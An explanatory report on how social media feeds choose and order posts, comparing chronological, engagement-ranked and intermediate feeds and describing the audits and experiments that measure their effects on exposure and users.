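# Chronological, engagement-ranked and intermediate social media feeds: effects on behaviour, satisfaction, perceived control and exposure

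## How a social media feed chooses and orders posts

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that a platform shows a user on its home screen. A chronological (or reverse-chronological) feed shows posts from the accounts the user follows, newest first. In an engagement-ranked feed, software orders posts by the predicted chance that the user will like, reply to, share, click or keep watching them. It often adds recommended posts from accounts the user does not follow. Facebook, Instagram and X (formerly Twitter) show a ranked feed by default and also offer a feed of followed accounts. Researchers and regulators have long argued over how the type of feed affects how long people stay, whether they like what they see, how much control they feel they have over it, and which political views they see.

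The software behind a ranked feed is a recommender system. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, describe it as an algorithm that picks which items from a large set to show a given user. Some selection is hard to avoid because there are so many posts. X users publish roughly 500 million a day, according to the platform's help page *For You Home Timeline Recommendations*. Even from friends and followed accounts alone, most Facebook users have more posts waiting than they could browse in one session, according to Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

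### From candidate posts to a finished feed

A ranked feed starts with a pool of candidate posts, from which the software fills the feed. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, the pool for the part of the Facebook feed that comes from a user's own connections contains posts from friends, followed Pages and joined groups. According to the May 2026 notes to its published code, X draws on a store of recent posts from followed accounts and a search through everyone else's posts. In that search, one neural network condenses the user's history of likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each post. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and retrieves the posts with the highest totals.

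The search relies on collaborative filtering, the idea that people who responded to the same things in the past will probably do so again. In *Uncovering the Interaction Equation*, Habib, Stoldt and colleagues (2024) concluded from company documents that YouTube, X and Reddit all begin their recommendations this way.

Filters then remove some posts from the pool. On X, these include duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from blocked or muted accounts or contain muted keywords. After ranking, a second set of filters removes deleted posts, spam and gore. These later checks are looser for accounts the user follows, so a post can be shown to an author's followers but not to other users. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code that X released in August 2026, counted 26 checks that apply only when the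 user does not follow the author.

On Facebook, a small, fast model cuts the remaining pool to about 500 posts before the heavier models run. Instagram's equivalent keeps about 700 posts and then scores about 500, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*.

The system then estimates how the user will react to each remaining post. X's notes list the chances of a like, a reply, a repost, a click, a pause to read, a new follow, a mute, a block or a report. Meta uses more than 100 prediction models for the Facebook feed. Some models predict reactions to the post itself, such as whether the user will scroll past it. Others predict later behaviour. One of Instagram's models, for example, predicts how much the first post in the feed will keep the user scrolling for the rest of the session. The inputs are mostly records of earlier behaviour, such as how many times in the last week the user scrolled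 quickly past a particular friend's posts.

The system combines the predictions into one score per post and sorts by it. Facebook then breaks up runs of posts from the same Page or group, adds recommended posts, and inserts advertisements last. A separate system has already gathered the recommended posts from public content and ranked them by its own predictions, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*. X instead ranks posts from accounts a user follows together with posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. By JOPR's reading, X gathers a few thousand candidates, selects 50 and shows 35, keeping the extras to replace posts that the late filters remove. At that stage, X also rearranges ordinary posts so that each advertisement sits next to material its buyer would accept.

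### The scoring rule

X publishes its rule for combining predictions, and it is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + … 

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will take a given action on this post, and each w is a weight that the company sets. The weights are positive for wanted actions and negative for mutes, blocks and reports.

Suppose the rule counts only two actions, with a weight of 1 for a like and 10 for a reply.

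| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 4% | 3% | 0.04 × 1 + 0.03 × 10 | 0.34 |

Post B ranks above post A, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. This order depends on the weight given to a reply. At a weight of 3, both posts score 0.13, and below that, post A ranks first. A company that raises the weight of replies moves posts that draw replies up everyone's feed, whether those replies are friendly or angry.

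In JOPR's reading of X's August 2026 code, a like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply has a weight of 5, the same ratio as in the example. Halving both of the example's weights halves both posts' scores, so their order doesn't change. Copying a post's link has a weight of 20. A report has a weight of −234, so it lowers a post's score 468 times as much as a like raises it. On the example's scale, a report would have a weight of −468, and even a 3 in 10,000 chance that the user will report post B would lower its score from 0.34 to slightly under 0.20, putting it behind post A.

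As JOPR points out, the formula multiplies each weight by a probability estimated separately for each viewer, and does not count the likes or reports a post has already received. Some users of X missed this and concluded from figures like these that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that their probability is usually tiny, and rare actions need large weights to have any influence. In post A, the like and the reply each contribute 0.10, even though their weights differ tenfold.

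After adding up each post's score, X multiplies it by 0.75 if the post is from an unfollowed account, or is a reply or repost from a followed one. If post B came from an unfollowed account, its score would fall to 0.255, which would still rank it above post A if A were an original post from a followed account. When several posts are by the same author, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on towards a minimum of 25%. X also occasionally moves a little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers up to around fifteenth place in the feed.

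### Why platforms rank for engagement

Most large platforms depend on advertising revenue, and the longer people stay in a feed, the more advertisements it can show them. *BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026), a paper on feeds that users design for themselves, identifies this as a strong incentive to optimise for engagement. Users spend more time in ranked feeds than in chronological ones.

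Behaviour is also easier to collect than stated preferences. A ranking model needs examples to learn from, and every session produces thousands of them without extra work, such as which posts a user paused on, skipped or watched to the end. Asking people what they want is slower, and few answer. Habib and colleagues suggest that YouTube relies more on viewing time than on likes because people watch far more videos than they rate.

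Meta says its aim is instead to show people what they find valuable. It treats behaviour as evidence of value, reasoning that someone who shares a post probably saw some worth in it. The company concedes that no single prediction measures value perfectly, and says it combines many to serve users over the long term. It also surveys some users about whether a post was "worth your time", and trains a model to predict the answer for other posts. However, that model is not among the predictions Meta uses most often, nearly all of which forecast whether someone will click, comment, share, watch or linger. In practice, then, Facebook mostly judges a post's value by how likely people are to react to it. Those reactions may not reflect what people value, because people often react impulsively to posts that they would not, on reflection, have chosen to see.

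### From chronological feeds to recommended ones

Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006 and was ranking it by default before the end of the decade. Twitter kept showing the newest posts first for much longer. In February 2016, users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter after hearing that the company planned to rank its timeline, but it introduced ranking that month. Instagram announced that it would also rank its feed a few weeks later. These early ranked feeds still drew mainly on accounts the user followed, but software now determined the order of posts, and therefore which ones would be too far down for users to reach.

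TikTok, which spread internationally from 2018, also chose which accounts' posts users saw. Its main feed, For You, consists largely of videos from accounts the viewer has never followed, so a new user can follow nobody and still have plenty to watch. TikTok said publicly in 2020 that it chose videos using the user's interactions, information about the video such as captions and sounds, and device and account settings. It said it treated finishing a long video as a strong sign of interest and did not directly consider a creator's follower count.

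Other platforms made similar changes. In July 2022 Instagram began to put more posts from unfollowed accounts into its feed. Users objected strongly, and the celebrity Kylie Jenner shared a petition to "Make Instagram Instagram again", according to Fortune (2023). Late that month Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, announced that the app would temporarily show fewer recommended posts. But by mid-2023 Meta's systems were recommending more than a fifth of what people saw in their Facebook and Instagram feeds. Facebook now also has a separate video tab. According to Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, the tab first narrows the available videos to about 1,000 candidates, chosen by the viewer's likely interest and not by who made them. The code that Twitter released in 2023 mixed posts from followed and unfollowed accounts in roughly equal parts, according to Habib and colleagues.

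Software took over the ordering of posts and the choice of sources at different times and to different extents. This is one reason the degree of curation, meaning how much software determines what a user sees, cannot be measured on a single scale.

### What X and Meta disclose in 2026

X has published more about how its feed works than any other platform. It released code for its For You feed in January 2026 and an update in May, which included the formula but not the values of the weights. On 13 August it added those values and its filters, making the public code about 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report reposted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

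X changes these weights over time, sometimes within months. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reported that in the 2023 code a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets, so a reply was worth 54 likes. By August 2026, a reply was worth 10 likes. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread posted by a user called Mick in early December 2026, reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72, and gives the weight on a like as 0.708. If his reading and JOPR's are both right, the penalty grew by 29% but fell from about 86 likes to 79 because the weight on a like grew faster. Mick also found that X had begun to label posts that fish for replies, and that predicted replies may no longer raise the scores of these posts. He could not confirm that the rule was active, because the last switch that controls it is missing from the public code.

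Published weights only partly explain how a feed ranks posts. They multiply probabilities produced by a large neural network trained on users' behaviour. X says it has removed every hand-written feature from this network, so the model contains no list of rules to read. The version X released in May for outsiders to run was a miniature one. The Hans Bredow Institute, a German media research body, doubted for similar reasons in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that publishing part of the code would bring clarity. Habib and colleagues argue that even someone who knows the exact weight of a like in the 2023 release cannot work out how much more football will appear after liking one post about football. Researchers have to observe the feed to find that out.

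Meta publishes no code or weights for its feeds. It describes the steps, several of the predictions and a few of the inputs to each, and warns that the models change frequently. These descriptions show that Facebook and Instagram rank by predicted reactions, as X does, but they are not detailed enough to work through an example like the one above with real figures. Both companies also describe an alternative that needs no predictions. Facebook and Instagram have a "Following" option that shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, and leaves out recommended posts. X describes its Following timeline as limited to accounts the user follows.

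## What the degree of curation means

The degree of curation is how far a platform's software, rather than the user's follows and the time of posting, determines which posts appear in a feed and in what order. It is a matter of degree because every feed uses some software. Even sorting friends' posts by time takes an algorithm, as Eckles (2021), an MIT researcher who had worked for Facebook and was advising Twitter, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking*. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (Chan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) adopts Rader and Gray's equally broad definition of algorithmic curation as "organizing, selecting, and presenting subsets of a corpus of information for consumption".

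In everyday usage, "algorithm" has a narrower meaning. *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with users of Mastodon, a network of independently run servers whose main feeds are chronological. Mastodon users often describe these feeds as "not using an algorithm", but those interviewed objected only to software that learns to maximise engagement or time spent. One participant who hated Twitter's feed was happier with the one on Bluesky, a similar network, partly because Bluesky lets users create their own algorithms. Her complaint was about what the software was designed to achieve and who controlled it, rather than how much it curated.

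### Five parts that vary separately

Eligibility rules determine which posts can appear in a feed. Mastodon has three feeds that all show the newest posts first and differ only in eligibility. The home feed contains posts from accounts and hashtags the user follows, the local feed contains public posts by everyone on the user's server, and the federated feed contains the public posts that the server has fetched from the wider network.

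The order of a feed affects which posts people choose to read, even when the posts are identical. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of ten posts and asked them to pick one to three they wanted to read more about. The researchers rotated the posts so that each one appeared in every position but kept the same neighbours. Moving a post from the top to positions six to ten lowered its odds of being picked by about 40%, but did not significantly change how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought it was.

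In a real feed, the order of posts also affects which ones people see, because they stop scrolling before the end. Instagram users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016, according to company figures cited in Arvind Narayanan's essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, 2023).

A feed's order can be personal or the same for everyone. Reddit's r/popular feed gathers active posts from nearly all of the site's communities and shows them to every user in the same order. A chronological feed of followed accounts has a different set of eligible posts for each user, but sorts them by time of posting for everyone.

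Feeds can also be ranked for different aims. Most large platforms rank mainly for engagement. In the system built by El Malki and colleagues, users write down what they want to see, and a language model rates how well each post fits. The system combines that ranking with rankings by engagement and recency using a weighted Borda count, which gives each post points for its position in each ranking and adds them up, with some rankings counting more than others.

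Finally, feeds differ in who can change them. People outside the company can build feeds for Bluesky, and *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) examines how they create and maintain these feeds. On most large platforms, only the company can alter the ranking, and users can at best switch it off. The paper adds that many users do not know what options they have.

Even those who do know may struggle to use them. In November 2025, X began ranking its Following tab with its AI model, Grok, but said users could restore chronological order through a menu, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Launches Following Feed on X*. Social Media Today reported that X had also started opening the app on the For You feed, even for people who had last closed it on Following. In February 2026, PiunikaWeb's *X Following feed not in chronological order* reported that the menu option could not be found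 on an Android phone, even after the app was updated and its cache cleared.

### From least to most curated

Eligibility, order and personalisation together give a rough ladder of feeds.

| Feed | Eligible posts | Order | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Followed accounts | Newest first | Mastodon's home feed |
| Chronological with filters | Followed accounts, minus some posts | Newest first | Mastodon's home feed with reposts hidden |
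| Ranked by general popularity | Most of the platform | Recent activity, the same for everyone | Reddit's r/popular |
| Personally ranked, followed accounts only | Followed accounts | Predicted interest of this user | X's Following tab, by default from November 2025 |
| Personally ranked, with recommended posts | Followed and unfollowed accounts | Predicted interest of this user | X's For You feed |
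| Recommended posts only | The whole platform, regardless of follows | Predicted interest of this user | TikTok's For You feed comes close |

Even in the least curated feeds, users do not choose every author they see. When Facebook and Twitter began in the 2000s, neither let users repost other people's posts, so a feed contained only posts by accounts the user had chosen. Narayanan calls this the subscription model. Reposting turned it into what he calls the network model, in which users also see strangers' posts that the people they follow have reposted. The term "chronological feed" usually refers to the network model.

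Filters raise the degree of curation only if the platform sets them. Tusky, an Android app for Mastodon, lets users mute a hashtag or hide reposts, which gives them more control without giving the platform any more. X's spam filters do raise the degree of curation, because the company decides what counts as spam.

Popularity ranking still depends partly on a post's age. Chan and colleagues recorded the top 100 posts on r/popular every two minutes for 11 months. Reddit does not publish its exact formula, so they estimated which features predicted that a post would still be in the top 50 two minutes later. Posts with twice as many votes in the previous ten minutes had 161% higher odds of staying, and posts with twice as many comments had 92% higher odds. Posts that were twice as old had 39% lower odds. These are correlations, and the causation may run both ways, since a high position also attracts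 votes and comments.

Some designs fall between the steps. Facebook's 2010 formula, EdgeRank, ranked a post higher if the user was close to the person who posted it or if it was a favoured type, such as a photo, and lower as it aged. Engineers set the rules by hand. The newest posts were usually near the top, but an older one from a close friend could come first. Twitter's first ranked feed was also a hybrid. According to Kokalitcheva's *Twitter's New Algorithmic Filtering Is Here and Optional* (2016), the app opened with the "best" posts from followed accounts, and refreshing it brought back the normal feed.

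The ladder is only a rough scale. X's ranked Following tab uses the user's follows to determine which posts are eligible, whereas r/popular does not use them at all, so r/popular is more curated on eligibility. X's tab is more curated on personalisation, and placing r/popular lower reflects a judgement that personal prediction is the greater intervention. One feed is clearly more curated than another only if its software controls every part of the feed at least as much and at least one part more.

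### Six posts under four rules

Suppose a user follows a local newspaper, a colleague, a football club and a sister, but not a certain comedian or cook. Each of these six accounts has published one post today. The last column gives the software's estimate of how likely the user is to react to each post.

| Post | Followed? | Age | Likes so far | Chance of a reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper: council budget | Yes | 1 hour | 40 | 2% |
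| Colleague: new job | Yes | 2 hours | 15 | 6% |
| Comedian: short video | No | 3 hours | 50,000 | 12% |
| Football club: match result | Yes | 5 hours | 9,000 | 4% |
| Cook: recipe | No | 6 hours | 700 | 7% |
| Sister: holiday photo | Yes | 8 hours | 12 | 30% |

Four of the rules on the ladder produce four different feeds. For simplicity, the popularity rule counts only likes.

| Place | Chronological | General popularity | Personal ranking, followed only | Personal ranking, with recommended posts |
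|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Newspaper | Comedian | Sister | Sister |
| 2 | Colleague | Football club | Colleague | Comedian |
| 3 | Football club | Cook | Football club | Cook |
| 4 | Sister | Newspaper | Newspaper | Colleague |
| 5 | – | Colleague | – | Football club |
| 6 | – | Sister | – | Newspaper |

If the user closes the app after reading two posts, they will see the council budget post only in the chronological feed. The sister's photo comes last in the chronological feed because it is old, and last in the popularity feed because few people have liked it, but it comes first in both personal feeds.

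Small adjustments can also change the order of posts. If the software multiplied the scores of posts from unfollowed accounts by 0.75, as X does, the recipe's score would fall from 7 to 5.25, placing it below the colleague's news.

### Why a chronological feed is not neutral

People often treat the chronological feed as what users would see if no one interfered. The Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act, a bill two members of the US Congress introduced in 2021, reflected this view. It would have made companies liable when their algorithms amplified misinformation that led to offline violence, but it exempted feeds ordered chronologically or by overall popularity.

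A chronological feed favours accounts that post often. Suppose a user follows ten accounts, one of which posts 20 times a day while the other nine post once each. The busy account produces 20 of the day's 29 posts, or 69% of the feed, although the user has expressed the same interest in all ten. The feed also favours accounts that post shortly before the user opens the app.

Engagement ranking has a similar weakness. If someone often reacts to one account, the software will predict a reaction to everything that account posts, and Narayanan notes that a few accounts would dominate a simple version of such a feed. Platforms therefore add rules that spread the feed's slots among authors. These rules may help explain a result in *More Accounts, Fewer Links*. Bandy and Diakopoulos audited Twitter with eight artificial accounts and found that its ranked timeline showed posts from more accounts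 than the chronological one did.

Simple rules are also easy to exploit. Eckles expected politicians to change how they posted if Twitter gave everyone a chronological feed, because their habits at the time suited the ranked one. Popularity rankings are easy to exploit too. During India's 2019 general election, Eckles and his colleagues observed groups coordinating posts to push dozens of political hashtags onto Twitter's list of trending topics.

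A less visible problem is that the platform's software helped to build the list of accounts a user follows. It suggests accounts to follow, ranks search results and shows some accounts more often than others, all of which affects who gains followers. Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich demonstrated the consequences with a simulation in *The Myth of the Algorithm* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023).

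In each round of the simulation, each of 100 accounts posts a random number that stands for its current interests. The posts most relevant to a user are those with numbers closest to the user's own. The software shows user i the posts with the lowest values of

dᵢⱼ − b × Iⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the numbers of users i and j. Iⱼ is 1 if account j belongs to a favoured group and 0 if it does not, and b is the size of the unearned boost that the group receives. Users then follow each account they see with a probability of 5%. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich measured how much the software amplified the favoured accounts. They divided the number of times those accounts appeared in ranked feeds by the number of times they would have appeared in chronological ones.

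If the software had given no boost during the first 50 rounds, a large boost afterwards produced a ratio of about 4. But if the same boost had applied from the start, the measured amplification disappeared, however large the boost. By then, users had followed so many of the favoured accounts that a chronological feed over-represented them just as much as the ranked feed did. When the earlier boost was much larger than the current one, the ratio fell below 1, as if the software were reducing the favoured accounts' exposure.

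As Lum and Lazovich acknowledge, real people do not follow accounts at random, so the size of these effects is a poor guide to what happens on any actual platform. The mechanism requires only that people sometimes follow accounts the software has shown them, and it does not always narrow what they see. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an audit of Twitter's "Who to Follow" suggestions, in which artificial accounts that ignored the suggestions ended up with more uniform networks than accounts that accepted them.

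Users also change whom they follow in response to the feed. Eckles gives the example of a relative who posts a lot about politics from the other side, but also about family and fishing. A ranked feed might hide most of the political posts and show the rest. A chronological feed would show them all, and the user might get annoyed enough to unfollow the relative. The chronological feed would then contain less cross-cutting content than the ranked one.

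### Profiling, chance and opposite aims

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed "not based on profiling", which broadly means one that does not use personal data to predict what a user wants. A chronological feed would qualify, but so would one that ranked every post by popularity, in the same order for all users.

It makes sense to say that software curates a feed only to the extent that its rule systematically gives some posts better places than others. If software shuffles the day's posts from followed accounts, every post has the same chance of coming first, and the order involves no judgement about the posts or the user. On this reading, a shuffled feed is neither curated nor chronological. On a more literal reading of the definition, it would count as heavily curated, because the clock no longer determines the order.

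A shuffle would still not treat accounts equally, because the account with 20 of the 29 posts would have a 69% chance of appearing first. If the software instead picked an account at random and then one of its posts, each of the ten accounts would have a 10% chance. There is no single neutral feed, because treating posts equally and treating accounts equally require different rules.

Random order is a useful comparison. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up online music markets and listed songs by downloads in some and in random order in others. Ranking by downloads made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict.

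Feeds with the same degree of curation can also have different aims. In the earlier example of a scoring rule, post B ranked above post A because a reply had a weight of 10. If the company changes that weight to −10, post B's score becomes −0.26 and post A's becomes 0, so post A moves ahead. The software still uses the same candidate posts and predictions, and has just as much influence over the feed, but it now ranks posts that are likely to draw replies lower instead of higher. Researchers have tried other aims on real platforms. One feed in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which Stafford summarises in *Another algorithm is possible*, favoured posts with support from both Republicans and Democrats.

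### What a comparison of two feeds can show

Most studies of curation compare a chronological feed with a platform's ranked feed, which usually differs in both which posts are eligible to appear and their order. When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a feed of posts and reposts from followed accounts, newest first. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) compared this group with users of the ranked feed, which added some posts from unfollowed accounts and moved older posts up. The comparison cannot separate how much of any extra reach for a politician's posts in the ranked group came from recommendations to people who did not follow the politician and how much came from higher placement in followers' feeds.

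Wang and Huang (2024) and *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) also compared Twitter's ranked and chronological timelines. In the 2023 study, the ranked timeline had a larger share of posts from accounts that users didn't follow, so the sources differed as well as the order.

The effects of personal ranking and recommended posts are hard to separate afterwards because the size of each effect depends on which change comes first. In the six-post example, the newspaper's post is first in the chronological feed and sixth in the personal feed with recommended posts. If the software ranks posts from followed accounts personally and then adds recommended posts, the ranking moves the newspaper's post down three places and the added posts move it down two more. If the software instead adds recommended posts while still showing the newest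 first, the newspaper's post stays at the top, and the later switch to personal ranking moves it down all five places.

Researchers could separate the effect of recommended posts from the effect of post order by comparing four groups, whose feeds either include or exclude recommended posts and use either chronological or personalised order. A smaller experiment could compare the ranked and chronological versions of X's Following tab, which draw on the same accounts.

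The difference between adding recommended posts and ranking posts for each user matters for any claim that "more curation" causes something. If people spend longer in a ranked feed than in a chronological one, recommended posts might keep them there by providing an endless supply, or personal ranking might do so by putting the most appealing posts first. Removing recommended posts would shorten visits if the supply was the cause, but not necessarily if the ranking was. The two changes could also have opposite effects, and comparing the two feeds would show only the net result.

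Most of these studies also test feeds ranked for engagement. If such a feed makes people angrier, the cause might be the ranking goal rather than the degree of curation, and a feed curated just as heavily for a different purpose might not have the same effect.

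## How audits and experiments compare feeds

Researchers can compare what two feeds show, such as how many sources or how much political content each includes. A separate question is how each feed affects its users, including how long they stay, how satisfied they are and what they come to believe.

In an algorithm audit, researchers infer how a ranking system behaves from what it shows to real or artificial accounts. Audits can therefore describe what people see, but measuring how a feed affects them requires an experiment that randomly assigns people to feeds. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so a later difference between them probably comes from the feed.

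| Design | Whose feed | What researchers can change | Can it measure effects on people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial accounts | Accounts run by software | Follows, behaviour, profile, type of feed | No |
| Captured feeds | Volunteers | Nothing | No |
| Platform-run control groups | Ordinary users | Whatever the company allows | Yes |
| Paid changes of setting | Recruited users | Which of the platform's own feeds they use | Yes |
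| Reordering extensions | Recruited desktop users | The posts the platform sends, and their order | Yes |
| Researcher-built feeds | Recruited users | Eligible posts and their order | Yes |

### Artificial accounts

Researchers use software to run "sock puppet" accounts, choosing whom each account follows and what it clicks so that they can change one thing at a time. Habib and colleagues used such accounts to measure how each kind of action affects a home feed. Likes and watched videos had the most influence on the topics YouTube showed, and joining communities had the most influence on Reddit. On X, every action had a weak or moderate effect, and follows had the most noticeable one.

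Two early audits compared Twitter's ranked and chronological timelines in spring 2020. Bandy and Diakopoulos sorted about 9,000 followers of US members of Congress into eight communities and picked a typical user from each. They built eight accounts, each following almost the same people as one of those users, and recorded the first 50 tweets in each timeline twice a day for a month.

On average, an account's ranked timeline contained tweets from 1,169 accounts over the month, compared with 663 in its chronological one. The ten most frequent accounts supplied 24% of the ranked tweets and 52% of the chronological ones. Links to outside websites appeared in 18% of ranked tweets and 51% of chronological ones. *Curating Quality?*, another test with accounts modelled on real users, also found that ranking cut exposure to outside links by roughly half. Bandy and Diakopoulos could not tell why ranking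 had this effect. Readers who follow a link may be less likely to return and like the tweet, or the software may have learned that links lead users to leave Twitter.

*Auditing algorithmic bias on twitter* (Bartley, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2021) compared four pairs of accounts, with one account in each pair on the ranked timeline and the other on the chronological one. The ranked timeline favoured tweets that already had many likes and retweets, and showed older tweets than the chronological one. Later papers call these differences popularity bias and recency bias, although "recency bias" here means a bias towards older tweets.

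Bartley and colleagues also found that ranking made exposure to followed accounts less equal. This and Bandy and Diakopoulos's result can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because Bandy and Diakopoulos also counted recommended posts, which made up 55% of their ranked timelines. For example, a user who follows ten accounts might see five posts from each in a chronological feed. A ranked feed of the same length might show 16 posts from one of those accounts, one from each of the other nine, and one from each of 25 accounts the user doesn't follow. The number of accounts would rise from 10 to 35, and the top ten accounts' share of the feed would fall from 100% to 50%. But among posts from followed accounts, the most-shown account's share would rise from 10% to 64%.

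### Why artificial accounts may not match real users

The accounts Bandy and Diakopoulos used never liked or clicked anything, so Twitter could personalise their timelines only by whom they followed. Those Bartley and colleagues used each followed fewer than 60 accounts, while three-quarters of Twitter users followed more than 150.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, tested how much audit design choices affect results. They trained models on timelines donated by volunteers to predict likes and retweets, then simulated ranked and chronological feeds for 6,363 French accounts. For accounts that followed 10 to 100 others, the typical ranked tweet was about two hours older than the typical chronological one. When the number of accounts followed varied realistically, the gap was 3 hours 44 minutes. An audit using only accounts that follow few others would therefore understate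 the age difference by almost half.

The effect of ranking on author variety also depends on how many posts an account reads. By one index, authors were 40% less varied in the ranked feeds than in the chronological feeds when the simulated users read ten tweets per visit, and 30% less varied when they read a realistic number. These feeds contained no recommended posts, which may be why ranking reduced variety here but increased it in Bandy and Diakopoulos's audit.

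Artificial accounts can also behave in ways that few people do. Some audits of YouTube used accounts that watched whatever the site recommended next, and found that watching misinformation led YouTube to recommend more of it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti contrast these audits with studies of real browsing records, which found that recommendations were not the main reason people watched extreme videos.

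In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) tried to make the behaviour more realistic. They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from the US election in November 2024. A language model, GPT-4o, read each post and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. They invented 14 people and gave each one 80 accounts. All 80 used the same instructions, but some showed X a different age, gender or location. This separated the effect of the profile from the effect of behaviour. The profile changes had no reliable effect on average, though there were signs that they shifted feeds in different directions for different invented people.

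The choice of feed made a clearer difference. Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the chronological feed, and their share was 39% higher in the ranked feed, a difference of about 1.5 percentage points. The share of political posts was only 14% higher, but because they made up 38% of the chronological feed, the difference was 5.4 points. Right-leaning posts were 23% more common in the ranked feed, while the share of left-leaning posts did not clearly differ.

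All these accounts were new, and the weeks after an election are unusual. The researchers also told the model to act on at least one post in five, which may be more than many people do. Artificial accounts can show how X treats a given pattern of behaviour, but not how common that pattern is or how the posts affect people.

### Recording what real users see

Researchers can instead ask people to install a browser extension that records the posts on their screens. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's extension, Horus, collected 16.7 million views of tweets from 739 active users in about 15 months. These recordings reflect real habits, contacts and histories. But collecting them is expensive and intrusive, and people who agree to it may not be typical.

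A recording of one feed also needs a baseline. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* compared what real Twitter users saw in the ranked feed with what they would have seen with ranking off. The paper describes this as an account of their experience, not a strict test of what the algorithm causes beyond users' own preferences.

Results can also depend on whether researchers count the tweets shown or the users who see them. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's simulation, ranking showed far-left users 34% more tweets by members of parliament from a far-left party, but 10% fewer far-left users saw at least one such tweet.

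### Experiments run by platforms

Companies can randomly assign feeds inside their own systems, which gives the strongest evidence about causes. These experiments can cover phones, and users do not need to install anything. In one experiment, Twitter kept 1% of users on a chronological feed, which gave Huszár and colleagues data on nearly two million people. Meta also worked with academics to assign some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds.

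Experiments run in collaboration with platforms are rare because the company decides whether to run them and what data to share. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) notes that these collaborations also attract criticism over researchers' independence.

Ranking can still influence a chronological control group. If someone finds a post in a ranked feed and reposts it, the repost appears in their followers' chronological feeds. This makes the two groups' feeds more alike.

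Averages across all users can also be misleading. Huszár and colleagues measured how much ranking amplified each party across a whole country. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did the same in their simulation, ranking seemed to favour the right, and showed tweets by far-right politicians 70% more often than chronological order did. But when they divided users by political leaning, they found that ranking mostly favoured politicians on each user's own side.

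### Experiments without the platform's help

Independent researchers can pay some participants to set their feed to ranked and others to chronological, as a field experiment on X did, and survey them before and after. This method works on phones but can test only feeds that the platform already offers. It also relies on participants to keep the setting, which is harder if the app reopens on a different feed.

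A browser extension can control which feed participants see. Wang and colleagues used one to give each participant a week of each X timeline, in random order. Researchers can then compare the same person's results under both feeds, although the first week's feed may still affect participants in the second week.

Extensions can also reorder posts, which lets researchers test rankings that no platform offers. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works on X. The extension intercepts posts before they appear and sends them to the researchers' server, which scores and reorders them. The extension then passes the new list to the page.

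*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) tested feed reordering with 1,256 people. Reordering delayed the feed's first opening by about three seconds, and only 24 participants mentioned the delay afterwards. The control group needs the same delay, because otherwise the experiment tests the effect of the wait as well as the ranking.

An extension normally works only with posts that the platform has already selected, so if X selects posts for engagement, a reordered feed will still consist of posts chosen that way. Researchers can insert other posts, but they have to find suitable ones and make the like and share buttons work. The experiment may also affect which posts the platform selects. When participants see less of a certain kind of post, they respond to it less, and X's software may then send them even fewer. The measured effect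 would combine the researchers' change with the change in X's selection.

Researchers have the most control when they build the feed themselves. On a mock platform, they can show everyone the same posts, which makes small effects easier to detect. But participants aren't using their usual accounts and may act differently because they know someone is watching.

Open platforms such as Bluesky allow a more realistic test, with feeds of real posts. Researchers could isolate the effect of order by showing two groups posts from accounts they follow and ranking the posts for only one group. But participants could easily open other feeds, and Bluesky's users may differ from Facebook's.

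### Effect sizes and people who do not comply

Studies measure outcomes on different scales, such as minutes per day or points on a survey. To compare results, researchers often divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how far individual scores typically are from the average.

SD effect = (average of treated group − average of control group) ÷ SD

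Suppose satisfaction scores out of 100 have a standard deviation (SD) of 20. If people with a chronological feed average 62 and people with a ranked feed average 64, the effect of the chronological feed is −2 ÷ 20, or −0.10 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the chronological feed is more satisfied than 46% of people with the ranked feed, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

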